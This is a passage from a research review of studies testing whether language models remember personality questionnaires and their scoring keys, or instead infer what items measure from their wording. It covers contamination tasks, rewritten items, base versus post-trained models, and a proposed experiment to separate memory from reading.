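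It is hard to check whether a particular model's training data included such pages, because developers of commercial models rarely give details of their data, as Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) note in *Dolma*. The Dolma dataset is an open collection of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, scientific papers, encyclopedias and other sources. Several of these sources are likely to contain personality items.

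Researchers can directly check the training data of a few open models for published questionnaires. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that highlights passages in an OLMo model's response that also occur in the model's training data. For one of these models, the tool searches all 3.2 billion training documents. Nobody appears to have published a search of this kind for personality questionnaires. A single item like "Worry about things" could also match ordinary writing, so several items in a row would be better evidence that the data includes the questionnaire. A document that contains the items may still lack the scoring key.

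There is good reason to expect that general-purpose chatbots were trained on well-known questionnaires, but no published search confirms this for any of them. Some specialised models certainly were, because their developers put the material in the training data. *FATE-5* (2026) presents a method for giving a model a chosen Big Five profile. Part of its training data is made by using published scoring keys to work backwards from a target score to the answers. For high extraversion, the answers are strong agreement with the normal items and strong disagreement with the reversed ones. For a target in the middle of the range, they are neutral. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes a model trained on thousands of records of answers to published questionnaires, along with 10,900 simulated records.

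### Five tests of familiarity

Researchers can rarely see a model's training data, so they usually infer contamination from what the model can do. The most systematic attempt is *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025), which tested 21 models with five tasks on four questionnaires. The paper appeared online in October 2025 and in a conference collection in March 2026. It describes high scores on any of the tasks as contamination, but the tasks measure familiarity, and contamination is one explanation for that familiarity.

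The study used four questionnaires that are popular in research on language models. Two were the BFI-44 and the PVQ-40. The third, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), asks about five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The fourth, the Short Dark Triad (SD-3), measures Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The study did not include the IPIP item sets that Salecha and colleagues used.

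The 21 models came from six families. The newest included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which their developers have since replaced. Each model did each task three times at a temperature of 0.7. The averages below cover all the models and all four questionnaires. GPT-5 on the BFI-44 is the clearest case of familiarity in the study.

| Task | What the prompt contained | Measure | Average | GPT-5 on the BFI-44 | Comparison level |
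|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an item | Questionnaire's name and the item's number | Similarity in meaning to the real item (1 is identical) | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.32, from a description of the trait |
| Supply a missing word | Item with its most informative word hidden | Share of words correct | 0.39 | 0.84 | No true guessing level |
| Name the trait | Questionnaire's name, its list of traits, and the item | F1 (1 is perfect) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20, guessing among five traits |
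| Score the answers | Item, trait and answer options | Average error in points | 0.44 | 0.00 | 1.60, guessing with five options |
| Hit a target score | Item, trait, answer options and the score to reach | Average error in points | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.73, guessing with five options |

### Remembering the words

In the first task, Han and colleagues asked models for the exact wording of a questionnaire item, such as item 17 of the BFI-44. They then compared each reply with the real item using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 for texts that mean the same thing and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They chose this over a word-for-word comparison because a model that has learned an item may paraphrase it.

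The models' replies had an average similarity of 0.31 to the real items. When Han and colleagues replaced the replies with a short published definition of the trait, which contained none of the items, the similarity was 0.32. The average of 0.31 is therefore not evidence that the models partly recalled the items.

This baseline may be too strict, because it uses the definition of the correct trait, while a model given only an item number has to know which trait that item measures. It may also be too lenient, because an invented item in the style of the questionnaire would probably resemble the real one more than a definition does. Either way, the average result is not evidence of verbatim memory.

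Han and colleagues also had another language model grade each reply from 1 ("highly dissimilar" to the real item) to 6 ("highly similar"), which shows differences between individual models more clearly. On the BFI-44, GPT-5 averaged 5.74, so it recited most of the items it attempted almost perfectly. Its embedding similarity was only 0.67, perhaps because the compared texts differed in whether they included the opening "I see myself as someone who…". The average grade was 4.63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 3.32 for GLM-4.5 and 3.07 for GPT-5 mini. The other 17 models all averaged about 2 or lower, so their replies were mostly unlike the real items.

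GPT-5 recalled other questionnaires much less well. The same grader scored its recall at 4.18 for the SD-3, 2.77 for the PVQ-40 and 2.12 for the MFQ.

Refusals make the recall figures harder to interpret. Han and colleagues removed them before averaging, and they counted "I don't have enough information" as a refusal. Such replies therefore don't lower a model's average, whereas made-up answers do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest similarity in the study, 0.95 on the MFQ, but it refused 96.9% of the time. With 32 items and three runs, that leaves three replies.

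A model may also refuse to reproduce items it has memorized. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 98.5% of requests to reproduce BFI-44 items but supplied 73% of the missing words in the second task.

The second task is probably the better test of whether a model has memorized the BFI-44. A psychology expert chose the most informative word in each item, and three other annotators largely agreed with the choices. The prompt showed the item without that word and did not name the questionnaire. With "reserved" hidden, for example, the item reads "I see myself as someone who is ___", which hundreds of adjectives could complete. GPT-5 supplied the right word for 84% of the items, and it is hard to see how it could have done so unless the items were in its training data.

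The average model scored 34% on the BFI-44. Han and colleagues could not calculate what a model with no exposure would score, so they used the 10th percentile of their 21 models as a rough floor, which was 16% for the BFI-44 and 41% for the PVQ-40. The PVQ-40 floor is probably higher because its portraits are longer. For example, a reader who sees that someone wants expensive things and thinks it important to be something can guess that the missing word is "rich". Han and colleagues warn that even the weakest models may have had some exposure, in which case the true floor is lower.

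### Knowing the trait and the scoring

Models did far better when they had to say which trait an item measures. Han and colleagues calculated an F1 score for each trait and averaged the scores over the traits. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* (precision) is the proportion of items the model assigned to the trait that belong there, and *R* (recall) is the proportion of the trait's items that it found. Guessing among five traits would give about 0.2. The 21 models averaged 0.94, and the lowest average, Qwen3-235B's, was 0.78.

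Because the prompt listed the traits, someone who has never seen the BFI could match "is reserved" to extraversion from the meaning of the words alone. Han and colleagues nevertheless treat this matching as memory of how the questionnaire works. The models that could hardly reproduce an item also did well on the matching task. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, supplied only 19% of the missing words on the BFI-44 but reached an F1 of 0.96 in matching.

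In the scoring task, the model had to state how many points each answer is worth. For the item "is reserved" on the extraversion scale, the correct scores run from 5 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree". The measure was the average difference between the model's points and the official ones.

If all correct scores are equally likely, a respondent who assigns points at random on a scale with *K* options will be off by (*K*² − 1)/(3*K*) points on average, which is 1.60 for five options and 1.94 for six. The models' average error of 0.44 is far below either figure, and nine of the 21 models scored the BFI-44 without error.

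Random guessing is a weak standard, though, because scoring most items takes no special knowledge. A model that gives more points for more agreement on every item will score all the unreversed items correctly. On a reversed item, it will give 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points where the key gives 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, an average error of 2.4. Sixteen of the 44 BFI items are reversed, so its overall error will be 2.4 × 16/44, or 0.87. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's error on the BFI-44 was also 0.87 in the published table, with no variation between runs. Its F1 for naming the traits was 0.98, so it apparently identified what the items measure but never reversed the scoring.

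By the same reasoning, the PVQ-40 results provide little evidence about whether models remember the scoring key. The PVQ-40 has no reversed items, so a model can score it perfectly by giving more points for greater resemblance.

At the other extreme, Llama 3.1 405B had an error of 2.25 on the BFI-44, which is worse than guessing and close to the 2.4 it would get by scoring every item backwards. It probably misread the task rather than learned the opposite of the key, especially since it did much better than chance at hitting target scores, which also requires knowing which way each item is scored.

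Even a perfect result on the BFI-44 doesn't prove that a model remembers the published key. The prompt named the trait and told the model to reverse-code items where required, so a model can work out whether to reverse-code "is reserved" from the item's meaning.

### Hitting a target score

In the fifth task, Han and colleagues gave the model an item, its trait and a score, and asked for the answer that produces that score. For example, to get 5 for extraversion on "is reserved", the model has to choose "strongly disagree". They used the lowest, middle and highest scores as targets. On a five-point scale, random answers miss the lowest and highest targets by 2 points on average and the middle one by 1.2, so the average error from guessing across the three targets is 1.73.

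The average error across all models and questionnaires was 0.45. On the BFI-44, GPT-5 and three other models had an error of 0.00, and GPT-5 nano also averaged 0.00 over its runs. Han and colleagues had expected accuracy to depend on memory of the exact wording and scoring procedure, but their results for individual models on the BFI-44 suggest that it doesn't have to.

| Model | Similarity of reproduced items | Missing words supplied | Scoring error | Target error |
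|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 84% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.28 | 21% | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.28 | 14% | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 36% | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.53 | 67% | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.26 | 21% | 0.87 | 1.04 |

Qwen3-14B showed little sign of having memorized the items, yet it scored them perfectly and hit nearly every target score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had memorized far more but was much worse at hitting target scores. GPT-4o could list the points for every answer but often failed to pick the answer that earned a given number of points, while Qwen3-235B had the opposite problem.

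General reasoning ability may explain more of this than memory does. The GPT-5, Qwen3 and GLM-4.5 models, which can reason at length before answering, had most of the lowest target errors. They could work out that a high extraversion score requires disagreeing with "is reserved" even if they had never seen the item.

The task also differs from an ordinary questionnaire because the prompt named the trait, supplied the target and asked the model to reach it. Han and colleagues describe the result as an ability to choose answers strategically, and their data support the claim that models have this ability. A model that receives only "is reserved" and a rating scale has no target unless it supplies one itself, and the experiment did not test whether models do that.

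### Well-known and less well-known questionnaires

If familiarity comes from training data, models should know the most widely published questionnaires best. Han and colleagues report that contamination was stronger for the BFI-44 and PVQ-40 than for the MFQ and SD-3, and they link the difference to how often other papers have cited each questionnaire.

| Questionnaire | Citations | Similarity of reproduced items | Missing words supplied | Naming the trait (F1) | Scoring error | Target error |
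|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFI-44 | 12,560 | 0.36 (0.32) | 34% (16%) | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| PVQ-40 | 7,087 | 0.37 (0.41) | 57% (41%) | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| MFQ | 4,226 | 0.17 (0.30) | 35% (25%) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| SD-3 | 3,369 | 0.24 (0.19) | 31% (18%) | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

The raw similarity figures fit this account, but the baselines weaken it. The PVQ-40 has the highest average similarity, but a definition of the value would have scored higher than the models did. The SD-3 has the fewest citations and the largest margin over its baseline. The missing-word results fit the account better, with margins of 18 percentage points for the BFI-44, 16 for the PVQ-40, 13 for the SD-3 and 10 for the MFQ.

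Citation counts are also an indirect measure of exposure, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. The BFI count is for a 2007 paper about a ten-item short version, and the PVQ count is for an overview of Schwartz's theory. Four questionnaires are too few to separate the effect of exposure from the effects of length, wording and number of reversed items. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that greater exposure produces greater familiarity.

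Among models from the same developer, larger ones were usually more familiar with the questionnaires. On the BFI-44, GPT-5 nano supplied 25% of the missing words, GPT-5 mini 57%, and GPT-5 84%. But Qwen3-235B supplied fewer missing words than the much smaller Qwen3-14B and was worse at naming traits.

### Knowing the typical results

None of the five tasks tested models' knowledge of how people usually score. A model could use that knowledge to give typical answers without drawing on any view of itself, so it matters separately from knowledge of the scoring key.

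*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) includes a small test of recall using the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The researchers asked three models for the published distribution of answers to each item in the 2022 survey and told them to give it only if they genuinely recalled it. They asked ten times per item, and all three models said every time that they did not recall it. This suggests that the models cannot readily recall exact percentages, although a model that declines to state a figure may still have a good idea of which answer is most common. The survey also measures attitudes rather than personality.

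Scoring a model's predictions would test what it knows without relying on its own report of what it remembers. *Can AI Understand Human Personality?* (2024) took this approach, asking AI systems, lay people and experts to predict how strongly people's answers to personality items correlate.

Models seem to know more about the classic projective tests, in which people describe or tell a story about an ambiguous picture. *GenPT* (2026) asked several models that can process images whether they recognised the pictures, which card of the Thematic Apperception Test a picture was, what trait that card is mainly used to assess, and how the pictures are usually interpreted. The researchers report strong evidence of contamination at all three levels they tested. A correct card number is much stronger evidence of exposure than a "yes" to "Have you seen this picture?", because a model can say yes to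 any picture.

### From knowing a key to using it

A scoring key shows which answers produce a given score, so it is useful only to a respondent who wants a particular score. The International Personality Item Pool's *Can information on the IPIP website be used to cheat* similarly notes that even a job applicant who works out which trait a set of items measures still doesn't know which traits the employer is looking for. The page adds that commercial questionnaires may score similar items quite differently.

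A model that answers as itself could aim for the traits people generally admire. GPT-5 could have done this perfectly on the BFI, since it was able to produce the highest and lowest score on every item of the 44-item version. But its BFI scores in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* were only about average for extraversion and well above the minimum for neuroticism, so it did not use the key to get the best possible score on every trait. It might still have aimed for a less extreme profile. Han and colleagues mention the concern that models reproduce the profiles they would be expected to have based on the scientific literature, but they did not test it.

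Inconsistent answers are further evidence that models often don't apply their knowledge of the scoring key. A respondent who used the key to present a chosen profile would agree with the normal items for a trait and disagree with the reversed ones, or the other way round, so both sets of items would give the same score. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) scored the two sets separately for 56 models and found that they often gave different profiles. Difficulty with the word "not" does not seem to be the cause, because the Big Five results barely changed when the researchers used only reversed items without negation.

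*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes the same kind of inconsistency in earlier work by Dorner and colleagues (2023), who gave three models the BFI-2, a newer version of the Big Five Inventory. The models tended to agree both with items that count towards a trait and with items that count against it, by up to 1.5 scale points. Agreeing with both kinds of item pulls the trait score towards the middle of the scale, so it is a poor way to reach a high or low score. The result doesn't rule out a weaker influence of the key on some answers, and nobody has shown that these models could pass the scoring task. But most models in the Han study could, so inconsistent answers probably don't come from not knowing which items are reversed.

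The desirability shift does not depend on memory of the exact wording, since Salecha and colleagues also found it with reworded items. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) came closest to studying recall and scores together. They gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had the models answer as those employees would on work-related questionnaires about engagement, job performance and attitudes to change. They then rated how closely each model's answers resembled the human data in averages, correlations and other statistical properties.

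One study tested whether 37 models remembered a questionnaire's items, either by asking for an item by its number or by showing one item and asking for the next. A reply counted as recall only if it was nearly identical to the published Lithuanian wording. Twenty-two models never succeeded, and the best one did so 4.7% of the time. The rank correlation between the models' recall and their answers' resemblance to the human answers was practically zero (−0.04).

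Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that verbatim memory does not explain why some models resembled people more closely than others. The low recall rates support this well. The correlation adds less support than it seems to, because more than half the models tied at zero and the rest differed by only a few successful replies. The result also may not apply to English questionnaires. One model, GLM-5.1, could not reproduce the Lithuanian items but wrote out what looked like the English version in its reasoning, and the researchers accept that models may have used such knowledge. They also measured how closely models' answers resembled those of particular employees, not how favourably models described themselves.

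No published experiment appears to have measured both a model's memory of questionnaire items and its self-ratings on those same items. A simple first study could use the missing-word task to find which items for one trait a model remembers, then check whether it rates itself differently on those than on the rest, after allowing for how desirable each item sounds. GPT-5 would be a poor subject because it missed only about seven of the 44 BFI items, but a model that remembers around half of them would allow a fair comparison.

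## Remembering a test versus reading what an item measures

A model could identify "is talkative" as a measure of extraversion because it learned the Big Five Inventory and its scoring key in training, or simply from the ordinary meaning of the word. Researchers often conflate these explanations. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, found that models can identify what published items measure, which they describe as consistent with the contamination that Han and colleagues reported. But a model that had never seen the questionnaires might do just as well.

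If models remember a test, a tester can write new items and keep them off the internet. But if models work out what an item measures by reading it, they will do so as quickly for a new item about talkativeness as for an old one, and the tester has to make the trait harder to recognize.

Item transparency is how easily a reader can tell from an item's wording which trait it measures, whether or not the reader has seen the item before. *Construct-irrelevant item attributes*, a framework for classifying questionnaire items, gives "I am conscientious" as an example of an extremely obvious item and "I enjoy detective stories", from the MMPI, as an example of a subtle one. The subtle item looks like a question about hobbies but could also indicate an interest in solving problems. Test developers usually include subtle items to make faking harder. Vidotto, Anselmi and colleagues (2018), in *Using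 Overt and Covert Items in Self-Report Personality Tests*, call the two kinds overt and covert, and also expect covert items to resist faking better.

People can also work out the purpose of a test they have never seen. Researchers who study job interviews call this the ability to identify criteria. According to *The Effect of a Dilemma*, earlier studies found that candidates who correctly identify what an interview assesses score higher. They also perform better on the job, so the skill is not just a way of cheating.

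### Published or new, obvious or unobvious

An item's text can be published or new, and the trait the item measures can be obvious or not. The four combinations differ in what a model could use to identify the trait.

| | Obvious trait | Unobvious trait |
|---|---|---|
| **Published text** | "Is talkative": memory or reading | "I enjoy detective stories": mainly memory |
| **New text** | A fresh paraphrase, such as "has plenty to say": mainly reading | A newly written item about an everyday habit: neither works well |

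Most research on models, including the trait-naming task in Han and colleagues, uses published items with obvious traits, which cannot separate memory from reading.

Published items whose wording does not make the trait obvious would give much better evidence of memory. The closest evidence comes from the *GenPT* study of projective tests, in which models knew what particular picture cards assess, something an ambiguous picture does not reveal by itself. This finding does not show whether the knowledge changes how models describe themselves. Nobody appears to have tried the same thing with subtle questionnaire items.

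New text with an obvious trait isolates reading what an item measures from remembering the test fairly well. Salecha and colleagues produced such text by paraphrasing their items, and found a similar desirability shift. But a paraphrase that keeps an item's meaning also keeps the trait visible. "Make friends easily" and "find it easy to make friends" are equally recognisable as extraversion items. The control therefore tests whether a model needs to remember the wording, but doesn't stop it from recognising the trait.

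Translation changes the wording even more. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave models the same questionnaires in Lithuanian and English. Answers to an item differed by an average of only 0.26 points between the languages and correlated at 0.89. Models could hardly ever recite the Lithuanian items, so they seem to have answered by reading the items rather than remembering them. A model might still connect a Lithuanian item with an English version it remembers, just as it might connect a close paraphrase with the original.

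Song and colleagues' main contribution concerns the remaining combination, in which the text is new and the trait is not obvious. They first posted their paper in September 2025 and revised it in 2026.

### Identifying the trait from the wording

Song and colleagues used eight open models, two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS. They showed each model one item and the definition of one trait or value, asked whether the item measures it, and repeated this for every pairing. The smaller GPT-OSS model often returned no answer, so the recognition results cover the other seven.

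They also used a sentence encoder, a type of embedding model, to find the definition closest in meaning to each item. The encoder can't answer questions or apply a scoring key.

The PVQ-21 and BFI-10 in the table are short versions of the PVQ-40 and BFI-44. A model that answers "yes" every time gets an F1 above zero, so the table includes that score for comparison.

| Material | Models' average F1 | F1 for always answering "yes" | Encoder correct | Encoder guessing |
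|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ-40 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 77.5% | 10% |
| PVQ-21 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 81.0% | 10% |
| BFI-44 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 77.3% | 20% |
| BFI-10 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 80.0% | 20% |
| Replies to user queries | 0.09 | at least 0.12 | 11.2% (values), 25.6% (traits) | 10%, 20% |

The encoder matched about four out of five questionnaire items to the right trait, and four other encoders gave the same general pattern. An item's wording is therefore usually enough to identify its trait without any memory of the test. Chatbots may still use what they remember, because a model that can tell what an item measures may also recognise the item.

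The replies in the last row come from a dataset that Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Value Portrait*. They collected 104 real queries from chatbot conversations, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby, and had GPT-4o write five replies to each. About 46 people rated how similar each reply was to their own thoughts and filled in the PVQ-21 and BFI-10. Song and colleagues tagged a reply with a trait or value if its similarity ratings had a correlation of at least 0.30 with the raters' scores on that trait or value.

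A tag therefore describes which people agree with a reply rather than what the reply is about. For example, one reply advises a lonely user to contact family, old friends or colleagues. Hardly any reader would guess from the text that its ratings correlated positively with achievement (0.49) and power (0.37) and negatively with benevolence (−0.34).

Some tags may also be accidental. Pairing the 520 replies with 15 traits and values gives 7,800 correlations. With about 46 raters each, around 170 of these would reach 0.30 by chance alone, and Song and colleagues used 514 tags. The tags do carry some information. When the researchers derived them from some participants and tested them on others, people gave higher ratings to replies that matched their questionnaire profiles, though the relationship was weak (partial correlations of 0.06 for values and 0.03 for traits).

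The recognition prompts also differed. The prompt for questionnaire items asked whether the item measures the trait, while the prompt for user queries asked whether the "question" primarily measures it. That is a stricter standard, especially since a reply can have several tags. The gap between 0.83 and 0.09 is probably too large for the wording alone to explain. But the low figure shows that these tags are hard to guess, not that the queries express a clear trait subtly.

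### Do answers group by trait?

If a model reads "has a forgiving nature" and "is considerate and kind to almost everyone" as signs of agreeableness, it may give them similar ratings. Song and colleagues measured this grouping with η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in item scores that the trait labels explain. For items *i*, grouped into traits *c* with *n*c items each, it is

η² = Σ *n*c(average for trait *c* − overall average)² / Σ(score of item *i* − overall average)².

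Suppose a model scores 5 and 4 on two agreeableness items and 2 and 1 on two neuroticism items. The overall average is 3, so the squared distances from it add up to 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10. The trait averages are 4.5 and 1.5. If each score equaled its trait's average, the sum would be 4 × 1.5² = 9. The trait labels therefore explain 9/10 of the variation, so η² is 0.9.

With *K* traits and *N* items, random labels explain (*K* − 1)/(*N* − 1) of the variance on average, which is 0.23 for the PVQ-40 and 0.09 for the BFI-44. The eight models' averages were far higher, at 0.526 and 0.492 respectively.

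A high η² could come from a stable character, from memory of the scoring key or from reading the items. On the BFI-44, a model can get a high η² without identifying the trait an item measures. A respondent who always picks the most favourable answer scores 5 on every item for four of the traits and 1 on every neuroticism item. All items for a trait then have the same score, so η² is 1.

Results for individual models also suggest that recognising the trait is neither sufficient nor especially important for consistent answers. GPT-OSS-120B had the best recognition on the BFI-44, with an F1 of 0.98, but its η² was only 0.146, which is not significantly above chance. Gemma 3 4B had the worst recognition, at 0.67, and the highest η², at 0.787. Across the seven models with both measures, the correlation between F1 and η² is about −0.7. Seven models that differ in many other ways are too few to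 establish a negative relationship, but these figures do not support the idea that better recognition produces more consistent answers.

### Questionnaire profiles and likely replies

Song and colleagues also asked whether a model's questionnaire scores match the replies it is likely to write. They took the *Value Portrait* replies and calculated the probability that each model would produce them in response to the original queries. A trait's score was the average log-probability of the replies tagged with it, averaged first within each query and then across queries:

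score(*c*) = average over queries *s* of [average over tagged replies *r* of log P(*r* | *s*)].

They then ranked the traits and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The long and short questionnaires agreed well, at 0.74 for values and 0.77 for the Big Five, although the short versions largely reuse items from the long ones. The reply probabilities agreed much less with the questionnaires, at 0.31 with the PVQ-40, 0.28 with the PVQ-21, 0.26 with the BFI-44 and 0.11 with the BFI-10. In all eight models, hedonism ranked lower and power higher in the replies than on the PVQ-40. For most other values and traits, the direction of the difference varied by model.

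The low agreement is a good reason not to predict a chatbot's replies from its questionnaire scores, but it is weaker evidence about why the two differ. Longer replies have lower total probabilities whatever values they express, and when the researchers corrected for length, agreement with the PVQ-40 fell from 0.31 to −0.04. The methods still disagreed after the correction, but the ranking of the values evidently depends a lot on how one scores the replies. The method also measures the probability of replies that GPT-4o wrote. For some models, these were among the more probable replies to a query, but other models usually gave higher probabilities to their own replies.

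The reply probabilities did not group by trait. Their η² averaged about 0.04 for values and 0.02 for the Big Five, no higher than for random labels. Song and colleagues take the contrast with the questionnaires as a sign that the grouping in questionnaire answers comes largely from transparent wording instead of stable dispositions.

That contrast looks less dramatic next to the human ratings of the same replies. A similar analysis of those ratings gave an η² of 0.084 for values, compared with 0.023 for random labels. For the Big Five it was 0.032 compared with 0.018, which was not statistically significant. A questionnaire written to measure a few traits will produce far more grouping than a varied collection of advice, whoever answers. The models did lack the small amount of grouping by value found in people's ratings, but this dataset can't show that they lacked anything for the Big Five.

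Instructions to imitate a demographic group had a similarly uneven effect. Song and colleagues told seven models to be, for example, left-wing or at least 80 years old, and compared the resulting changes in the models' values with real group differences in the European Social Survey. The cosine similarity between the changes and the real differences averaged 0.60 for the PVQ-40 and 0.47 for the PVQ-21, but −0.03 for the reply probabilities. Transparent items may make the task easier, because a model can apply a stereotype about old people to a portrait that is plainly about tradition. With the replies, it would have to express the same difference through advice about loneliness or a selfish husband.

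### Rewriting the items

Questionnaires and replies differ in almost every way, so Song and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They rewrote all 84 items of the BFI-44 and PVQ-40 to make the traits less obvious, but kept the answer scale, the intended trait and the direction of scoring. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say", which describes a behaviour instead of naming a trait.

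| | BFI-44, original | BFI-44, rewritten | PVQ-40, original | PVQ-40, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder correct | 77% | 48% | 78% | 43% |
| Models' recognition (F1, all eight models) | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| η² | 0.492 | 0.241 | 0.526 | 0.432 |
| η² for random labels | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Rank correlation with reply probabilities | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.42 |

On the BFI-44, η² fell in all eight models (*p* = 0.004). After subtracting the η² obtained with random labels, more than 60% of the grouping disappeared. On the PVQ-40, η² fell in five models and rose in three, and the average change was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.078). This result is inconclusive, and the PVQ-40 is a weak test of the theory because the models recognised the rewritten values almost as well as the originals.

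The rewritten BFI-44 items also remained partly recognisable. The researchers expected this, since an item that gives no hint of its trait would probably not measure it. If transparency matters, some grouping should therefore remain, and the experiment can't show how much would be left without transparency.

A bigger problem is that rewriting the items changed more than their transparency. It also replaced published text with new text, so a model that relied on memory would have lost its cue. An ordinary paraphrase of each item, as transparent as the original, would have separated the two effects, but the experiment did not include one. The results for paraphrased items in Salecha and colleagues suggest that new wording alone makes little difference, but that study used different models and items, and measured the shift towards favourable answers instead of η².

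The new items are also more closely tied to human life. "Tends to be lazy" became "leaves the laundry until there is nothing left to wear", and "can be tense" became an item about a clenched jaw and tight shoulders. A chatbot can give some sort of answer about whether it is lazy, but the laundry item doesn't apply to it. If it disagrees with such items for that reason, its scores will stop grouping by trait even if it can identify exactly what they measure.

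Many of the rewritten items probably also sound less clearly good or bad. For example, leaving the laundry is a milder fault than laziness. A model that picks favourable answers would then have fewer cues to the favourable answer, which would lower η². Song and colleagues did not report desirability ratings for either version, so their results cannot show whether a drop in η² comes from the trait being less obvious or from the best answer being less obvious.

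The rewritten items may also be worse measures of the traits. Song and colleagues checked them with the encoder and the language models, but they don't report asking people whether the meaning was the same. Nor do they report giving the new version to a human sample to test whether, for example, people who keep conversations going also score high on extraversion. The paper's human data come from *Value Portrait* and the European Social Survey, neither of which used the rewritten items.

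An earlier attempt described in *Value Portrait* shows why such a check matters. GPT-4o wrote 80 replies, each meant to express a particular value without naming it, but only nine correlated with the intended value when people rated them. The failure rate for the 84 items is unknown, but it is probably much lower because rewriting a proven item is easier than inventing a reply.

After the items were rewritten, average agreement between the models' answers and the reply probabilities rose for both questionnaires. If rewriting had simply ruined the items, the new answers would be mostly noise and agreement should have fallen. This is only modest evidence, because a ranking of five traits is a coarse measure and the reply probabilities have problems of their own. The experiment shows that models' apparent consistency on the BFI-44 depends heavily on how the items are phrased. One plausible reason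 is that models recognize the trait being measured, but there are others.

### Base and post-trained models

Song and colleagues also compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 30B. Base models often fail to follow questionnaire instructions, so the researchers measured the probability each version assigned to each numbered answer instead of asking for written ratings.

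On the original PVQ-40 items, average η² was 0.417 for the base models and 0.613 for the post-trained ones, and η² rose in all four pairs. On the rewritten items, the average barely changed, from 0.453 to 0.447. Song and colleagues suggest that post-training strengthens a model's responses to particular values when the wording makes those values easy to recognise.

The evidence for this is thin. With four pairs, the smallest *p*-value the statistical test can produce is 0.0625, which is the value obtained. The largest increase on the original items came from Gemma 3 4B, whose base version had an η² of only 0.194 on those items but 0.457 on the rewritten ones. Transparency can't explain why a base model would answer the less obvious items more consistently. The BFI-44 also showed no such pattern, although rewriting had the clearer effect on that questionnaire.

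The method has its own limits. Both versions received plain prompts, without the chat formatting that post-trained models normally get. For the post-trained models, value profiles from this method correlated with those from written answers at between 0.54 and 0.98, so the two methods gave rather different results for at least one model.

Post-training changed the level of the scores more consistently. Scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.88 points. The corresponding scores from the reply probabilities rose in seven comparisons and fell in five, with an average change of zero. Post-training changed the reply probabilities similarly across the four pairs, but different values changed on the questionnaire.

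### An experiment to separate memory from reading

Nobody appears to have varied memory and transparency independently in the same model. To do so, researchers could write a new questionnaire with obvious and subtle items for each trait. Obvious items would name the trait or describe typical behaviour, while subtle ones would sound neutral, like the MMPI item about detective stories. One group of people would first answer all the items, so that the researchers could discard any that failed to measure the intended trait. A second group would guess what each item measures and rate how desirable it sounds.

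The researchers would then divide the items into two halves, each containing both kinds. They would train one copy of an open model on documents that present the first half as a published test with its scoring key, and another copy on similar documents about the second half. Every item would be familiar to one copy and new to the other, so differences between the items would cancel out.

*Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) offers a partial precedent. It describes a model trained on people's answers to 30 IPIP items, then tested on 20 other IPIP items and the 60 items of the BFI-2. The researchers used the 20 items to choose which version of the model to keep, so these items were not fully independent of its development. The IPIP has also been online for decades, and the underlying language model's original training data may have included all 50 items. Newly written items would avoid that problem.

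Both copies would rate themselves on every item, once with no mention of a test and once with a prompt that names the questionnaire. If the desirability shift depends on reading what an item measures, naming the test should move answers to the obvious items about equally in both copies and hardly affect the unobvious ones. If it depends on memory, each copy should shift more on the half it was trained on. The unobvious items would be the most informative, because a model can't tell which answer is favourable without the scoring key. If only the copy trained on those items shifted on them, that would be direct evidence that a model uses a remembered key when it describes itself.

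A third copy, trained on the items without the key, would show whether familiar wording is enough to produce the effect. The researchers would also have to check that each copy had learned its half, for instance by asking it to score sample answers to the unobvious items. Otherwise, the lack of a shift could just mean that the training had failed.

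## Whether the shift is a bias or the character the model was trained to have

A model's favourable answers to a personality test could be true even if it recognises the test, whether from memory or by reading the items. A model that describes itself as considerate and calm may be distorting its answers, or it may write considerate and calm replies most of the time.

Calling the shift a social desirability bias combines three claims:

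1. Models' answers move in the direction that people judge favourably.
2. The answers move because the model recognises a test.
3. The answers move away from those that would describe the model accurately.

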